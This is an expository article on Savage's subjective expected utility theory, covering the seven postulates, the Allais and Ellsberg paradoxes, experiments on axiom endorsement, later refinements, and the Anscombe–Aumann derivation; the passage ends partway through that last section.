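# Savage's Subjective Expected Utility Theory

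## Acts, states and the sure-thing principle

Subjective expected utility theory is an account of how a person should choose when the results of a choice depend on facts the person does not know. The standard version comes from the American statistician Leonard J. Savage, who laid down seven postulates about a person's preferences between uncertain courses of action in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven chooses as if they had a probability for every event and a utility for every result, and always took the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the person values a result, and expected utility is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Savage derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the preferences instead of assuming them at the start.

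Savage wanted a foundation for statistics. Most statisticians of his day took probability to be a property of repeatable processes, such as coin tosses. On that view, a scientific hypothesis is either true or false, and evidence can never make it 80 percent probable. Nor does it make sense to calculate which of several actions is most promising given an experiment's results. Savage thought this was a serious shortcoming. He held that probability measures one person's confidence in a proposition, and that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. To give "confidence" a definite meaning, he tied it to what the person would choose.

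Savage built partly on earlier work. He credits his view of probability mainly to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the modern theory of utility to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. He cites the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey for the point that a theory of partial belief has to start from decisions. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe two strands. Ramsey and de Finetti took the value of money for granted and derived probabilities from bets, while von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities for granted and derived utilities from choices between lotteries. (This description leaves out that Ramsey also sketched a way to derive utilities from preferences.) Savage combined the two strands in one system.

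### A decision as a table

Savage defines the world as whatever the person is uncertain about. A state is a description of every relevant aspect of the world, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. For example, if the world is a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, there are 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains twelve of them. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act.

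In Savage's example, a man volunteers to finish making an omelet after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and he must either use it or waste it. There are three possible acts and two possible states of the egg.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs destroyed |
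| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, but the saucer needs washing | Five-egg omelet, but the saucer needs washing |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

Using the saucer is not the best act in either column, but a sensible cook may well choose it. The right choice depends on how likely he thinks a rotten egg is and how much he minds each of the six consequences. Savage's theorem separates these two judgments.

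The table looks too simple for real decisions, and Savage considers two objections. First, the man may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. There are then four states, because the egg may be good or rotten, and one rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelet. Second, a ruined omelet may force a further choice between toast and a restaurant. The list of acts was then incomplete and should include "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A whole plan therefore counts as one act, which the person chooses once. Taken to the limit, this would require everyone to choose a single policy for the rest of his life. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous" and works with problems small enough to manage.

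### Preference as an ordering

The postulates can be read as predictions of what people do or as standards of consistency, like the rules of logic. Savage thinks they are crude but sometimes useful as predictions, but the use he cares about is as standards, "to police my own decisions for consistency". People break the rules of logic too, and when they notice, they usually look for the mistake. Savage asks readers to treat each postulate the same way, and to consider how they would react if they caught themselves violating it.

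The first postulate, P1, concerns preference alone. Write f ≤ g when the person does not prefer act f to act g. P1 has two parts:

- For any two acts, f ≤ g or g ≤ f (or both, in which case he is indifferent).
- If f ≤ g and g ≤ h, then f ≤ h.

Savage defends transitivity, the second part of P1, by describing his own reaction. When he finds that he has preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f, he feels uncomfortable, much as he does when two of his beliefs contradict each other, and he readily reverses one of the three preferences. His case for completeness, the first part, is weaker. A person who cannot decide between two careers is not obviously indifferent between them, and a theory could leave some pairs of acts unranked. Savage conjectures that this approach would be unproductive, losing much power for little realism, but he concedes that only someone who explored it with enthusiasm could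 settle the matter. P1 ensures that any finite list of acts contains at least one that the person ranks no lower than any other, a modest but necessary result.

### The sure-thing principle

The second postulate is far more important, and Savage introduces it with an example. A businessman is thinking of buying a piece of property, and he considers the next presidential election relevant to the deal. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican were going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat were going to win. So he buys without knowing who will win. The rule behind this reasoning, which Savage calls the sure-thing principle, is that if a person would not prefer f to g knowing that event B obtains, and would not prefer f to g knowing that it does not, then he does not prefer f to g.

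The rule cannot serve as a postulate in this form because it refers to what the person would prefer if he *knew* something, and the system so far does not define knowledge. Savage avoids this problem by comparing acts that differ only inside B, since what the person would prefer on learning that B obtains cannot depend on what the acts yield outside B. In the table below, each letter may stand for a single consequence or for a pattern of consequences over the states in that column.

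| Act | If B obtains | If B does not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| f | a | c |
| g | b | c |
| f′ | a | d |
| g′ | b | d |

Suppose the acts f and g have c in common outside B. Replacing c with any other common part d gives the acts f′ and g′. Postulate P2 requires that if f ≤ g, then f′ ≤ g′.

P2 makes it possible to define preference given an event without mentioning knowledge. A person holds f ≤ g given B if he ranks f no higher than g after both acts are altered outside B so that they agree there. P2 guarantees that this ranking doesn't depend on which such alteration is used. An event is null if the person is indifferent between every pair of acts given that event. He treats a null event as virtually impossible, and what happens in it never affects his choices.

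Pawitan and Lee point out that the businessman compares two acts while P2 involves four, so the story illustrates a different rule, dominance, better than it illustrates P2. The businessman's rule still follows from P1 and P2. Suppose f ≤ g given B, and f ≤ g given not-B. Take a third act h that matches g inside B and f outside it. The acts f and h differ only inside B, where h matches g, so f ≤ h. The acts h and g differ only outside B, where h matches f, so h ≤ g. By P1, f ≤ g.

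The businessman's reasoning tacitly assumes that his purchase does not affect the election. Without that assumption, the principle can give bad advice. A student might argue that an evening of revision is a waste if she is going to pass the exam and also a waste if she is going to fail, so she should go out. But whether she passes may depend on whether she revises, so "she passes" cannot serve as a state in Savage's scheme. Suitable states would be "she passes either way", "she passes only if she revises" and "she fails either way". Revising is better in the second state, so going out is no longer better in every state. Savage defines all acts over the same fixed list of states, so whoever draws up the table must choose states that the acts do not affect.

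### Allais's lottery

The best-known challenge to P2 comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. He offers two choices between gambles with stated chances.

In the first situation, Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 gives $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second situation, Gamble 3 gives $500,000 with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing, and Gamble 4 gives $2,500,000 with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing.

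Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. They would not risk a certain fortune for the chance of a larger one, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they see little difference between a 0.10 and a 0.11 chance of winning, so they choose the bigger prize. To show how these choices violate P2, Savage imagines a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
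|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Let B be the event that the ticket is one of the first eleven. If B does not occur, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. If B occurs, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. By P2, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

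No choice of utilities gets round the conflict. Write u for the utility of each prize. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0),

and taking 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 gives, by the same kind of subtraction, exactly the reverse inequality.

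Savage reports that he too chose Gambles 1 and 4 at first, and that he still felt drawn to them when he wrote the book. But looking at the table, he saw that if the ticket is numbered 12 to 100, his choice makes no difference in either situation. If it is numbered 1 to 11, he faces the same choice in both situations, between an outright gift of $500,000 and a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, and he prefers the gift. So he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and he describes the switch as correcting an error. He compares himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly more, but who then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

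A defender of the first choices can reject the comparison. Ticket 1 is the only losing ticket out of a hundred under Gamble 2, but one of ninety under Gamble 4. The table shows "$0" for ticket 1 in both gambles, but drawing it may hurt a good deal more under Gamble 2. Savage can allow for this because he counts anything that may happen to the person as a consequence, including bitter disappointment. If the two outcomes really differ, the table is wrong and the choices do not violate P2. But Savage acknowledges, in discussing a similar case, that if someone redescribes the consequences whenever a choice looks awkward, no choice could contradict the theory.

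Suppose, as a further argument for Savage, that somebody draws the ticket and reveals only that its number is 11 or lower. The payoffs that can still occur are now the same in both situations. A person with Allais's preferences must then either choose differently in the two situations because of what the excluded tickets would have paid, or, in one of them, drop the gamble he picked before the draw. Savage's analysis of delayed choice rules out both, because on his account a person who waits to learn whether B obtains picks the act he prefers given B. A defender of Allais's preferences can still accept the first option and insist that the risks he ran matter after they have passed. That position is coherent, but harder to accept than it seemed before the draw.

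### Ellsberg's urn

Allais gives the chooser all the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, turned to cases in which the chooser does not know all of them. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, present his most famous example with $10 prizes. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or blue in a proportion the chooser does not know.

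| Act | Red (30 balls) | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| g | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| f′ | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| g′ | $0 | $10 | $0 |

People typically prefer g to f, and f′ to g′. The two acts in each pair pay the same on blue, while on red and yellow f pays the same as f′ and g the same as g′. P2 therefore rules out this combination of preferences, just as it did in the example with tickets 12 to 100.

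The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting at unknown odds. Act g wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls, while f wins on anywhere from 30 to 90. Act f′ wins on exactly 30, while g′ wins on anywhere from none to 60. In each pair, the chooser takes the act whose odds he knows. If told that blue cannot matter because it pays the same under both acts, he will answer that it does. Adding $10 on blue turns the bet on yellow into a bet on a known total of 60 balls, and turns the bet on red, whose odds were known, into a bet on the unknown mixture. A column that is the same for both acts can therefore still change what the chooser knows about each act as a whole.

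This is a more serious problem for Savage's project than Allais's example, because Ellsberg's chooser seems to have no probabilities at all, whereas Allais's may accept the stated probabilities and reject only the way expected utility combines them. The preference for f′ over g′ would show that Ellsberg's chooser thinks red more probable than yellow, but the preference for g over f would show the opposite. Ellsberg makes the same point with two urns of a hundred balls, one with red and black in an unknown ratio and one with fifty of each. He reports that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but prefer to bet on the second urn whichever colour is chosen. No assignment of probabilities fits these preferences either. He concludes that in such cases many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to the postulates, even on reflection.

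### Whether people accept the principle on reflection

Ellsberg based his report on a large number of answers that he admits he collected "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Later researchers have tried to find out under better conditions whether people who violate P2 do so deliberately.

Esponda and Vespa suspected that many do not. They split P2 into two parts. The first, the businessman's step, requires that when two acts agree outside B, a person chooses between them now as he would if he knew that B obtained. The second requires that his choice given B not vary with the common payoff elsewhere. Ellsberg's reversal could come from a failure of either part, but only a failure of the second looks like a considered taste for known odds. Esponda and Vespa gave 1,164 subjects five problems, including Ellsberg's urn and two of Allais's problems. One version was standard, and the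 other stated what the subject would receive if the ball was blue and asked for a choice in case it was not. Subjects in both versions chose before the draw, so the versions differed only in presentation.

Depending on the problem, between 20 and 70 percent of subjects broke the businessman's step by answering the two versions differently. In the Ellsberg problem, violations of P2 fell by about half in the second version. In the Allais problem described above, they did not fall on balance, because about as many subjects moved away from P2 as towards it. Esponda and Vespa showed the Allais gambles outcome by outcome, much as Savage did, and saw relatively few reversals to begin with. For the urn, they also tried only pointing out that the choice makes no difference if the ball is blue, which produced no statistically significant improvement. Subjects apparently had to imagine that the ball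 was not blue.

So a good part of the Ellsberg pattern probably does not reflect a reasoned rejection of Savage's theory, though the rest may. The second version is also not neutral, since it directs attention away from the total of sixty balls, which ambiguity-averse choosers cite to defend their choices.

A more direct method is to show people the rule and their own breach of it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted each of several rules to make choices on their behalf. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and those who had broken a rule they had adopted could change the choice, drop the rule, or leave the conflict alone. The rule closest to P2 was branch independence, under which replacing a part that two lotteries share with a different shared part should not change which lottery a person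 prefers. Eighty-two percent of the subjects adopted it, and only 15 percent adopted its opposite, which was included to check whether people would agree to anything. About a quarter of those who adopted the rule then broke it, giving 22 cases. In 55 percent of these cases the subject changed the lottery choices to fit the rule, in 41 percent the subject left the conflict alone, and nobody simply dropped the rule. These revisions seem to resemble Savage's own change of mind, though the evidence is only 22 cases from a single test of the rule.

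The result held up less well under a different design. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that absurd opposites had made the sensible rules look better than they would alone. They removed the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and let all subjects revise their choices, including those who had never adopted a rule. Only 40 percent of the 237 subjects adopted branch independence. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended by endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the subject ended by rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Across four rules, about 70 percent of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional, and for branch independence alone, intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes. They also cite an experiment by Paul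 Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) with 29 subjects and hypothetical choices. In that study, and in later ones with real money, experimenters argued with subjects about their specific choices, and many subjects kept their violations.

The drop from 82 to 40 percent suggests that neither experiment simply measured a settled attitude. Both used lotteries with stated probabilities, so they bear on Allais's objection far more than on Ellsberg's. Branch independence is also not quite the same as P2, because it concerns shared payoffs that have the same probability, while P2 concerns payoffs shared in the same states. A person could therefore violate branch independence without violating P2.

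Even a perfect experiment would not fully settle the dispute. How many people follow or endorse a rule does not show whether it is a valid norm, since they may break it by mistake, as they do the rules of long division, endorse it because it sounds tidy, or reject it because they have misunderstood it. But Savage cannot dismiss the evidence, because he rests the postulates on the reader's own reaction to them and has no deeper proof that a rational person must agree. He holds that anyone whose preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle "after thorough deliberation" must abandon or modify the principle. For that person P2 fails, and preference given an event, on which Savage builds the rest of his derivation, no longer has a fixed meaning.

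## How preferences yield a probability and a utility

A person who satisfies P1 and P2 has a ranking of all acts and, for every event B, a ranking of acts given B. These rankings contain no numbers. Savage adds five more postulates, which let him first derive a probability from the person's choices between bets and then use that probability to measure utility.

### Betting on events

A person prefers consequence x to consequence y if he prefers the constant act that gives x to the constant act that gives y. P3 requires him to rank x and y the same way given any event that is not null. Learning that such an event obtains may change which act he prefers, but it cannot reverse a preference between consequences or reduce it to indifference. This requirement is plausible only if the descriptions of the consequences include everything important to him, since someone may prefer a new bathing suit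 to a new tennis racket until he learns that the picnic will be far from water.

To find out which of two events a person thinks more probable, Savage would offer a bet rather than ask. He doubts that "more probable to me" has a clear meaning without further analysis, and a feeling that never affected a choice would be irrelevant to a theory of decision. For example, a man has just taken a brown egg and a white egg out of his icebox. He may name one of them, and he wins a dollar if that egg is good. Whatever happens, he will also get two good eggs in exchange for these, so only the dollar is at stake. If he would rather name the brown egg, he thinks it more probable that the brown one is good.

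A person's choice between bets on two events would reveal little about which he thinks more probable if it depended on the prize. P4 therefore requires that anyone who would rather bet on A than on B for one prize would do so for any other. Savage concedes that a man might choose differently for a penny than for a dollar, because a penny is not worth the trouble of thinking. He deals with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. P5 requires only that the person prefer some consequence to some other, since otherwise there would be nothing to bet for.

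Event A is then at least as probable as event B if the person ranks a bet on A at least as high as a bet on B for the same prize. This ordering of events is complete and transitive because the ranking of acts is. It also has a property that resembles addition. Let x be the prize, y the worse consequence, and D an event that overlaps neither A nor B. The table shows the case where A and B also do not overlap each other.

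| Bet on | A | B | D | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | y | y |
| B | y | x | y | y |
| A or D | x | y | x | y |
| B or D | y | x | x | y |

The first two bets agree on D, where both give y. Replacing y with x on D turns them into the last two bets, and by P2 this cannot change which one the person prefers. So A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or D" is at least as probable as "B or D". The choosers in Ellsberg's example break this rule, where A is red, B is yellow and D is blue.

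### From an order to numbers

An order with these properties need not come from any probabilities. Suppose the world has only five states, a, b, c, d and e, and a person makes four judgments:

- a is more probable than "b or d".
- "c or d" is more probable than "a or b".
- "b or e" is more probable than "a or d".
- "a, b or d" is more probable than "c or e".

If each state had a probability, then adding the four inequalities would make each state's probability appear equally often on both sides, so the total would have to exceed itself. Yet a complete order on events can contain all four judgments and still obey the rule about D. Savage did not know in 1954 whether such orders existed, and in his second edition he credited Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg (1959) with showing that they do.

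P6 excludes such cases by requiring that the person can divide the world very finely. If he prefers act h to act g, then for any consequence x, however good or bad, there must be some division of the world into finitely many events such that he still prefers h when either act is changed to give x throughout any one of them. For bets, this means that if he thinks C more probable than B, he can add any one of the small events to B and still think C more probable. Savage defends this with the example of a coin, not necessarily fair, that is tossed many times. With enough tosses, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that adding it to B does not change which event the person would rather bet on.

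If the person thinks the coin is fair, he regards all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses as equally probable. Suppose he thinks rain tomorrow is more probable than any 307 of these sequences together and less probable than any 308. His probability of rain then lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or roughly between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Twenty tosses give more than a million sequences and narrow the range to less than a millionth.

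Savage proves that P6 provides the same kind of scale without a fair coin, because it lets the person divide the world into n equally probable events for any n. Let k(B, n) be the largest number of these events that are together no more probable than B. The personal probability of B is then

P(B) = lim k(B, n)/n as n grows without limit.

No other probability fits the person's order, because any candidate must give each of the n events a probability of 1/n and so must put P(B) between k/n and (k + 1)/n for every n. The probabilities of events that do not overlap also add. If B and C do not overlap, k(B, n) + k(C, n) differs from the count for "B or C" by at most 1, and this difference, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows.

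This argument covers only finitely many events at a time. Most modern probability theory also assumes countable additivity, which means that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Savage does not make this a postulate, because he knows of no argument that a person who violates it is inconsistent. For example, someone might think every positive integer is equally likely to be the true one. Each integer then has probability 0, but the even numbers together have probability 1/2 and all the integers together have probability 1.

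P6 does settle another disputed question, since it implies that a possible event with probability zero is no more probable than an impossible event. Suppose a marksman shoots at a wall. An ideal point on the bullet may strike an ideal line on the wall, though the probability of this is zero. The mathematician Bernard Koopman would have called this more probable than an impossible event because it can happen. Savage replies that he sees no reason to suppose that a person would definitely rather stake a gain on the line than on an impossibility. If a real dot and a real band replace the point and the line, the probability is above zero, however small they are.

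Preference given an event also yields conditional probability. Given D, a person would rather bet on B than on C exactly when he thinks "B and D" more probable than "C and D". His probability for B given D is therefore P(B and D)/P(D). This implies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities based on evidence.

### Measuring utility

The second stage begins by showing that only the probabilities of the consequences matter, and not which events produce them. Suppose B and C are equally probable and do not overlap, and an act gives x on B and y on C. Swapping x and y leaves the person indifferent. If the act gave y everywhere else, the swap would just turn a bet on B into a bet on C, and by P2 what the act gives elsewhere is irrelevant. A series of such swaps can turn any act with finitely many consequences into any other act with the same distribution. Savage can therefore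 work with gambles, and he shows that they meet the conditions from which von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utility:

- The person can rank all gambles, and the ranking is transitive.
- If he prefers gamble G to gamble F, he also prefers "G with probability p, otherwise H" to "F with probability p, otherwise H", for any gamble H and any p above zero.
- If he ranks G between a better gamble and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to him as G.

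The first condition follows from P1. For the second, take an event D with probability p and two acts that both give H outside D, while one gives F and the other gives G within it. By P2, the preference between the acts depends only on the preference between F and G given D, which must match the overall preference between F and G. To see why, suppose p is one tenth and divide the world into ten equally probable events, each containing the consequences of F and G in the same proportions as the whole world. Whichever gamble a person prefers given one of these events, he prefers given each of them, and therefore overall. P6 covers the values of p that such divisions do not reach. It also gives the third condition, because the mixture improves as the chance of the better gamble rises, and P6 prevents it from jumping from worse than G to better than G.

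Now give the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For any consequence x there is exactly one probability p at which the person is indifferent between x for certain and a p chance of the best consequence, with the worst otherwise. The utility of x is p. (If there is no best or worst consequence, any two that he does not rank equally can fix the scale, which then extends beyond them.)

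The rule of maximizing expected utility follows by substitution. Suppose a gamble gives consequences x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace each xᵢ with the equivalent chance u(xᵢ) of the best consequence. The second condition ensures that the person is indifferent to each replacement. He ends up with a single chance of the best consequence, equal to

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and the worst consequence otherwise. He prefers a higher chance to a lower one, so he ranks gambles by this sum, which is their expected utility.

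The omelet example shows how probability and utility work together. Suppose the man gives a six-egg omelet a utility of 1, a five-egg omelet 0.90, and the loss of all the eggs 0. Washing the saucer lowers his utility by 0.05, and destroying a good egg lowers it by 0.10. Let r be his probability that the sixth egg is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl then has an expected utility of 1 − r, breaking it into the saucer has 0.95 − 0.10r, and throwing it away has 0.80 + 0.10r. He should use the bowl if r is below about 0.056, use the saucer if r is between about 0.056 and 0.75, and throw the egg away if r is higher.

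### Infinitely many consequences and the full theorem

The derivation is now complete for acts with finitely many consequences. Savage adds P7 to cover infinite sets of consequences because they often make the mathematics simpler, even though real consequences might always be finite in number, since one could round a human lifespan to the nearest microsecond. P7 requires that if a person does not prefer act f to any of the consequences of act g, he does not prefer f to g. Likewise, if he does not prefer any of the consequences of g to f, he does not prefer g to f. Both conditions also apply to preferences given any event.

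P1–P6 do not guarantee this, as an example of Savage's shows. The states are the positive integers, with the uniform probability described above. The consequences are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and each number is its own utility. A person ranks acts by expected utility plus a bonus, which is the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of the probability that the act gives at least 1 − ε. The bonus is 0 for any act with finitely many consequences, so the person ranks gambles by expected utility alone. Suppose f gives 0 on odd numbers and 1 − 1/n on each even number n. Its expected utility is 1/2 and its bonus is 1/2, for a total of 1, so the person prefers f to every single consequence. Raising the 0 on odd numbers to 1/2 produces an act with a total of 1.25. The person therefore prefers the new act to f, which P7 forbids because the person also prefers f to every consequence the new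 act can give.

| Postulate | Requirement | Job in the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive | Supplies the order that the numbers must match |
| P2 | What two acts have in common does not affect their ranking | Defines preference given an event, and makes the order on events behave like addition |
| P3 | The ranking of consequences is the same given any non-null event | Ensures that a better consequence on a non-null event improves an act |
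| P4 | Which event a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | Lets bets define "more probable" |
| P5 | The person prefers some consequence to some other | Provides a prize |
| P6 | The world divides into events too small to reverse a strict preference | Turns the orders into numbers |
| P7 | An act that is no better than any consequence of g is no better than g, and likewise for "no worse" | Covers acts with infinitely many consequences |

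By Savage's theorem, a person's preferences satisfy P1–P7 if and only if he ranks acts by their expected utility for some probability P over events and some utility u over consequences. P is finitely additive, and every event contains events of any smaller probability, while u is bounded and not constant. Only one P fits the preferences, though this leaves open whether P measures what the person believes. The utility is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so au + b serves as well as u for any positive a and any b. Pawitan and Lee point out that the person need not be aware of either his probability or his utility.

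The theorem assumes a ranking of all acts, which nobody can observe. Echenique and Saito (2015) found an exact test of the theory for finite data on how people divide a budget between assets that pay money in different states. The test assumes that the utility of money is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the test on language models and reports that nobody seems to have done so yet.

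### Later work on the postulates

P6 excludes every finite set of states. It would require dividing the world into events that are each less probable than the least probable non-null state, but one of those events must contain that state. Adding coin tosses to the description of the world can satisfy P6 only if their number is unlimited. Unlike transitivity, P6 is not a standard of consistency, because someone whose only uncertainty is one roll of a die can maximize expected utility and still violate it.

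In *Savage for dummies and experts*, Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) show that a weaker assumption can replace P6 for acts with finitely many consequences. It consists of two conditions. The first rules out any infinite sequence of non-overlapping, equally probable events that are not null. Any probability measure must satisfy this condition, because the probabilities of such events would add up to more than 1. The second says that if improving an act on an event B would change it from worse than another act g to better than g, then making the improvement on only some part of B would make the act exactly as good as g. Their proof derives expected utility directly, without using von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles. It allows some finite worlds, such as a fair die with just two possible prizes, but not a loaded die, because no part of a more probable face matches a less probable one. The resulting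 probability need not be countably additive, but Abdellaoui and Wakker identify the extra condition on preferences that makes it so.

Savage's postulates imply that utility is bounded, but he did not know this in 1954. He thought a bound was reasonable but did not want to assume one, because statisticians often let the penalty for a wrong estimate grow with the square of the error. According to a footnote in the 1972 edition, he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered the implication later.

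To see why, suppose utility has no upper limit. Some act f then gives a utility of at least 2 with probability 1/2, at least 4 with probability 1/4, at least 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If we keep enough of these terms and replace the rest with a poor consequence, we get an ordinary gamble whose expected utility is as high as we like. Since f is at least as good as any such gamble, it is better than every consequence. Let f′ be f with a better consequence on the first event. By P2 and P3, the person prefers f′ to f. But f is better than every consequence of f′, so by P7 the person cannot prefer f′ to f. The same argument in reverse rules out utility without a lower limit. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) avoids the bound by using a different condition, truncation-continuity, which allows for quantities that follow a normal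 distribution.

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, showed that P3 follows from the other postulates, a fact researchers had overlooked for more than sixty years. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 Is Redundant"*, corrected the original note's wording of P5 and P6, but the proof does not depend on either postulate.

To check the result, suppose a person ranks x at least as high as y, but prefers y to x given B. By P2 he then prefers the act "y if B, otherwise x" to x for certain. But neither consequence of that act is better than x, so P7 rules this out. Learning B therefore cannot reverse a preference between consequences. Suppose instead that he prefers x to y, but is indifferent between them given B. Betting on B with x as the prize is then no better than betting on an impossible event, and by P4 the same is true for every other prize. All consequences are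 therefore equally good given B. By P7 he is then indifferent between all acts given B, so B is null.

Both halves of this argument use P7. The theorem does not need P7 if there are only finitely many consequences, but Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) point out in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility* that P3 is then indispensable. They also prove that none of the other six postulates is redundant, by constructing for each one a set of preferences that violates it alone. Their example for P4 has three consequences. The worst is always worth 0 and the best 3, but the middle one is worth 1 in odd-numbered states and 2 in even-numbered states. The person ranks the three consequences in the same order in every state, so P3 holds. But when the prize is the middle consequence, he may prefer to bet on one event rather than another because he values the prize more there, not because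 he thinks the event more probable.

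## The Anscombe–Aumann derivation and state-dependent utility

Savage spends much of his derivation building a scale of probability from preferences alone. In *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann take such a scale as given, in the form of a roulette wheel, which shortens the derivation to a few lines. The shorter derivation also makes it easier to see a weakness in both, which is that the probability they produce is unique only on the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state.

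### Horses and roulette wheels

A roulette lottery gives prizes with known probabilities. A horse lottery gives a roulette lottery that depends on which horse wins a race, and the horses' probabilities of winning are not given. The possible winners correspond to Savage's states, and two are enough here. The horse lottery [R, T] gives roulette lottery R if horse A wins and roulette lottery T if horse B wins.

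The original paper, as Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) explain in *About Subjective Probability*, assumes expected utility twice. The person ranks roulette lotteries in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern require, and he ranks in the same way the roulette lotteries whose prizes are themselves horse lotteries. Two further assumptions connect the rankings:

- **Monotonicity in the prizes.** If he likes roulette lottery R′ at least as much as R, then replacing R with R′ on any one horse never makes a horse lottery worse.
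- **Reversal of order.** He does not care whether the wheel spins before the race or after it. Suppose the wheel gives him an even chance of [R, T] and [R′, T′]. He finds this exactly as good as waiting for the race and then getting an even chance of R and R′ if A has won, or of T and T′ if B has won.

The lecture notes *Subjective Probability* add a strict form of monotonicity, under which a person who prefers R′ to R also prefers getting R′ whichever horse wins to getting R whichever horse wins. Without this condition, he could be indifferent between all horse lotteries.

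Most authors now use a version that Peter Fishburn published in 1970, which has five axioms about a single ranking of horse lotteries. The ranking is complete and transitive, and the person is not indifferent between all acts. Independence and continuity carry over from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for gambles. Under independence, mixing two acts with a third in the same proportion does not change their ranking. Under monotonicity, an act that is at least as good as another on every horse is at least as good overall. Fishburn does not need reversal of order as an axiom because he defines mixing two acts as mixing what they give on each horse.

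### The proof in two steps

Since horse lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, they have a utility function U for which the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. Let z stand for "no prize", and set U[z, z] to 0.

Now take an even mixture of [R, z] and [z, T]. If A wins, it gives an even chance of R and z, and if B wins, an even chance of z and T. An even mixture of [R, T] and [z, z] gives exactly the same things. The two mixtures must therefore have the same utility:

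½U[R, z] + ½U[z, T] = ½U[R, T] + ½U[z, z].

Since the last term is 0, this simplifies to

U[R, T] = U[R, z] + U[z, T].

The utility of a horse lottery is thus a sum with one term for each horse. At this point the terms can be unrelated, so the person might like a prize if A wins and dislike the same prize if B wins.

Monotonicity supplies the connection. Let u be his utility for roulette lotteries received whichever horse wins, with u(z) = 0. Unless he treats a win by A as a null event, the term for A must rank roulette lotteries just as u does. Both are expected utilities, and two expected utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. With z as the common zero, the term for A is a·u(R) and the term for B is b·u(T), where neither a nor b is negative. Choosing the unit of U so that a + b = 1 gives

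U[R, T] = a·u(R) + b·u(T).

The weights a and b are the personal probabilities of the two horses. We can measure them by asking what chance of a prize at roulette the person finds exactly as good as the same prize on horse A. If the answer is 0.3, the bet on A, worth a·u(prize), equals the roulette lottery, worth 0.3·u(prize), so a = 0.3. Anscombe and Aumann define a person's probability for a horse as this equivalent chance at roulette.

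### What the wheel buys and what it costs

The roulette wheel supplies the fine gradations of probability that Savage needed P6 to obtain, so the theory covers cases with only a few states, such as a race between two horses or one roll of a loaded die, and the proof uses only elementary algebra.

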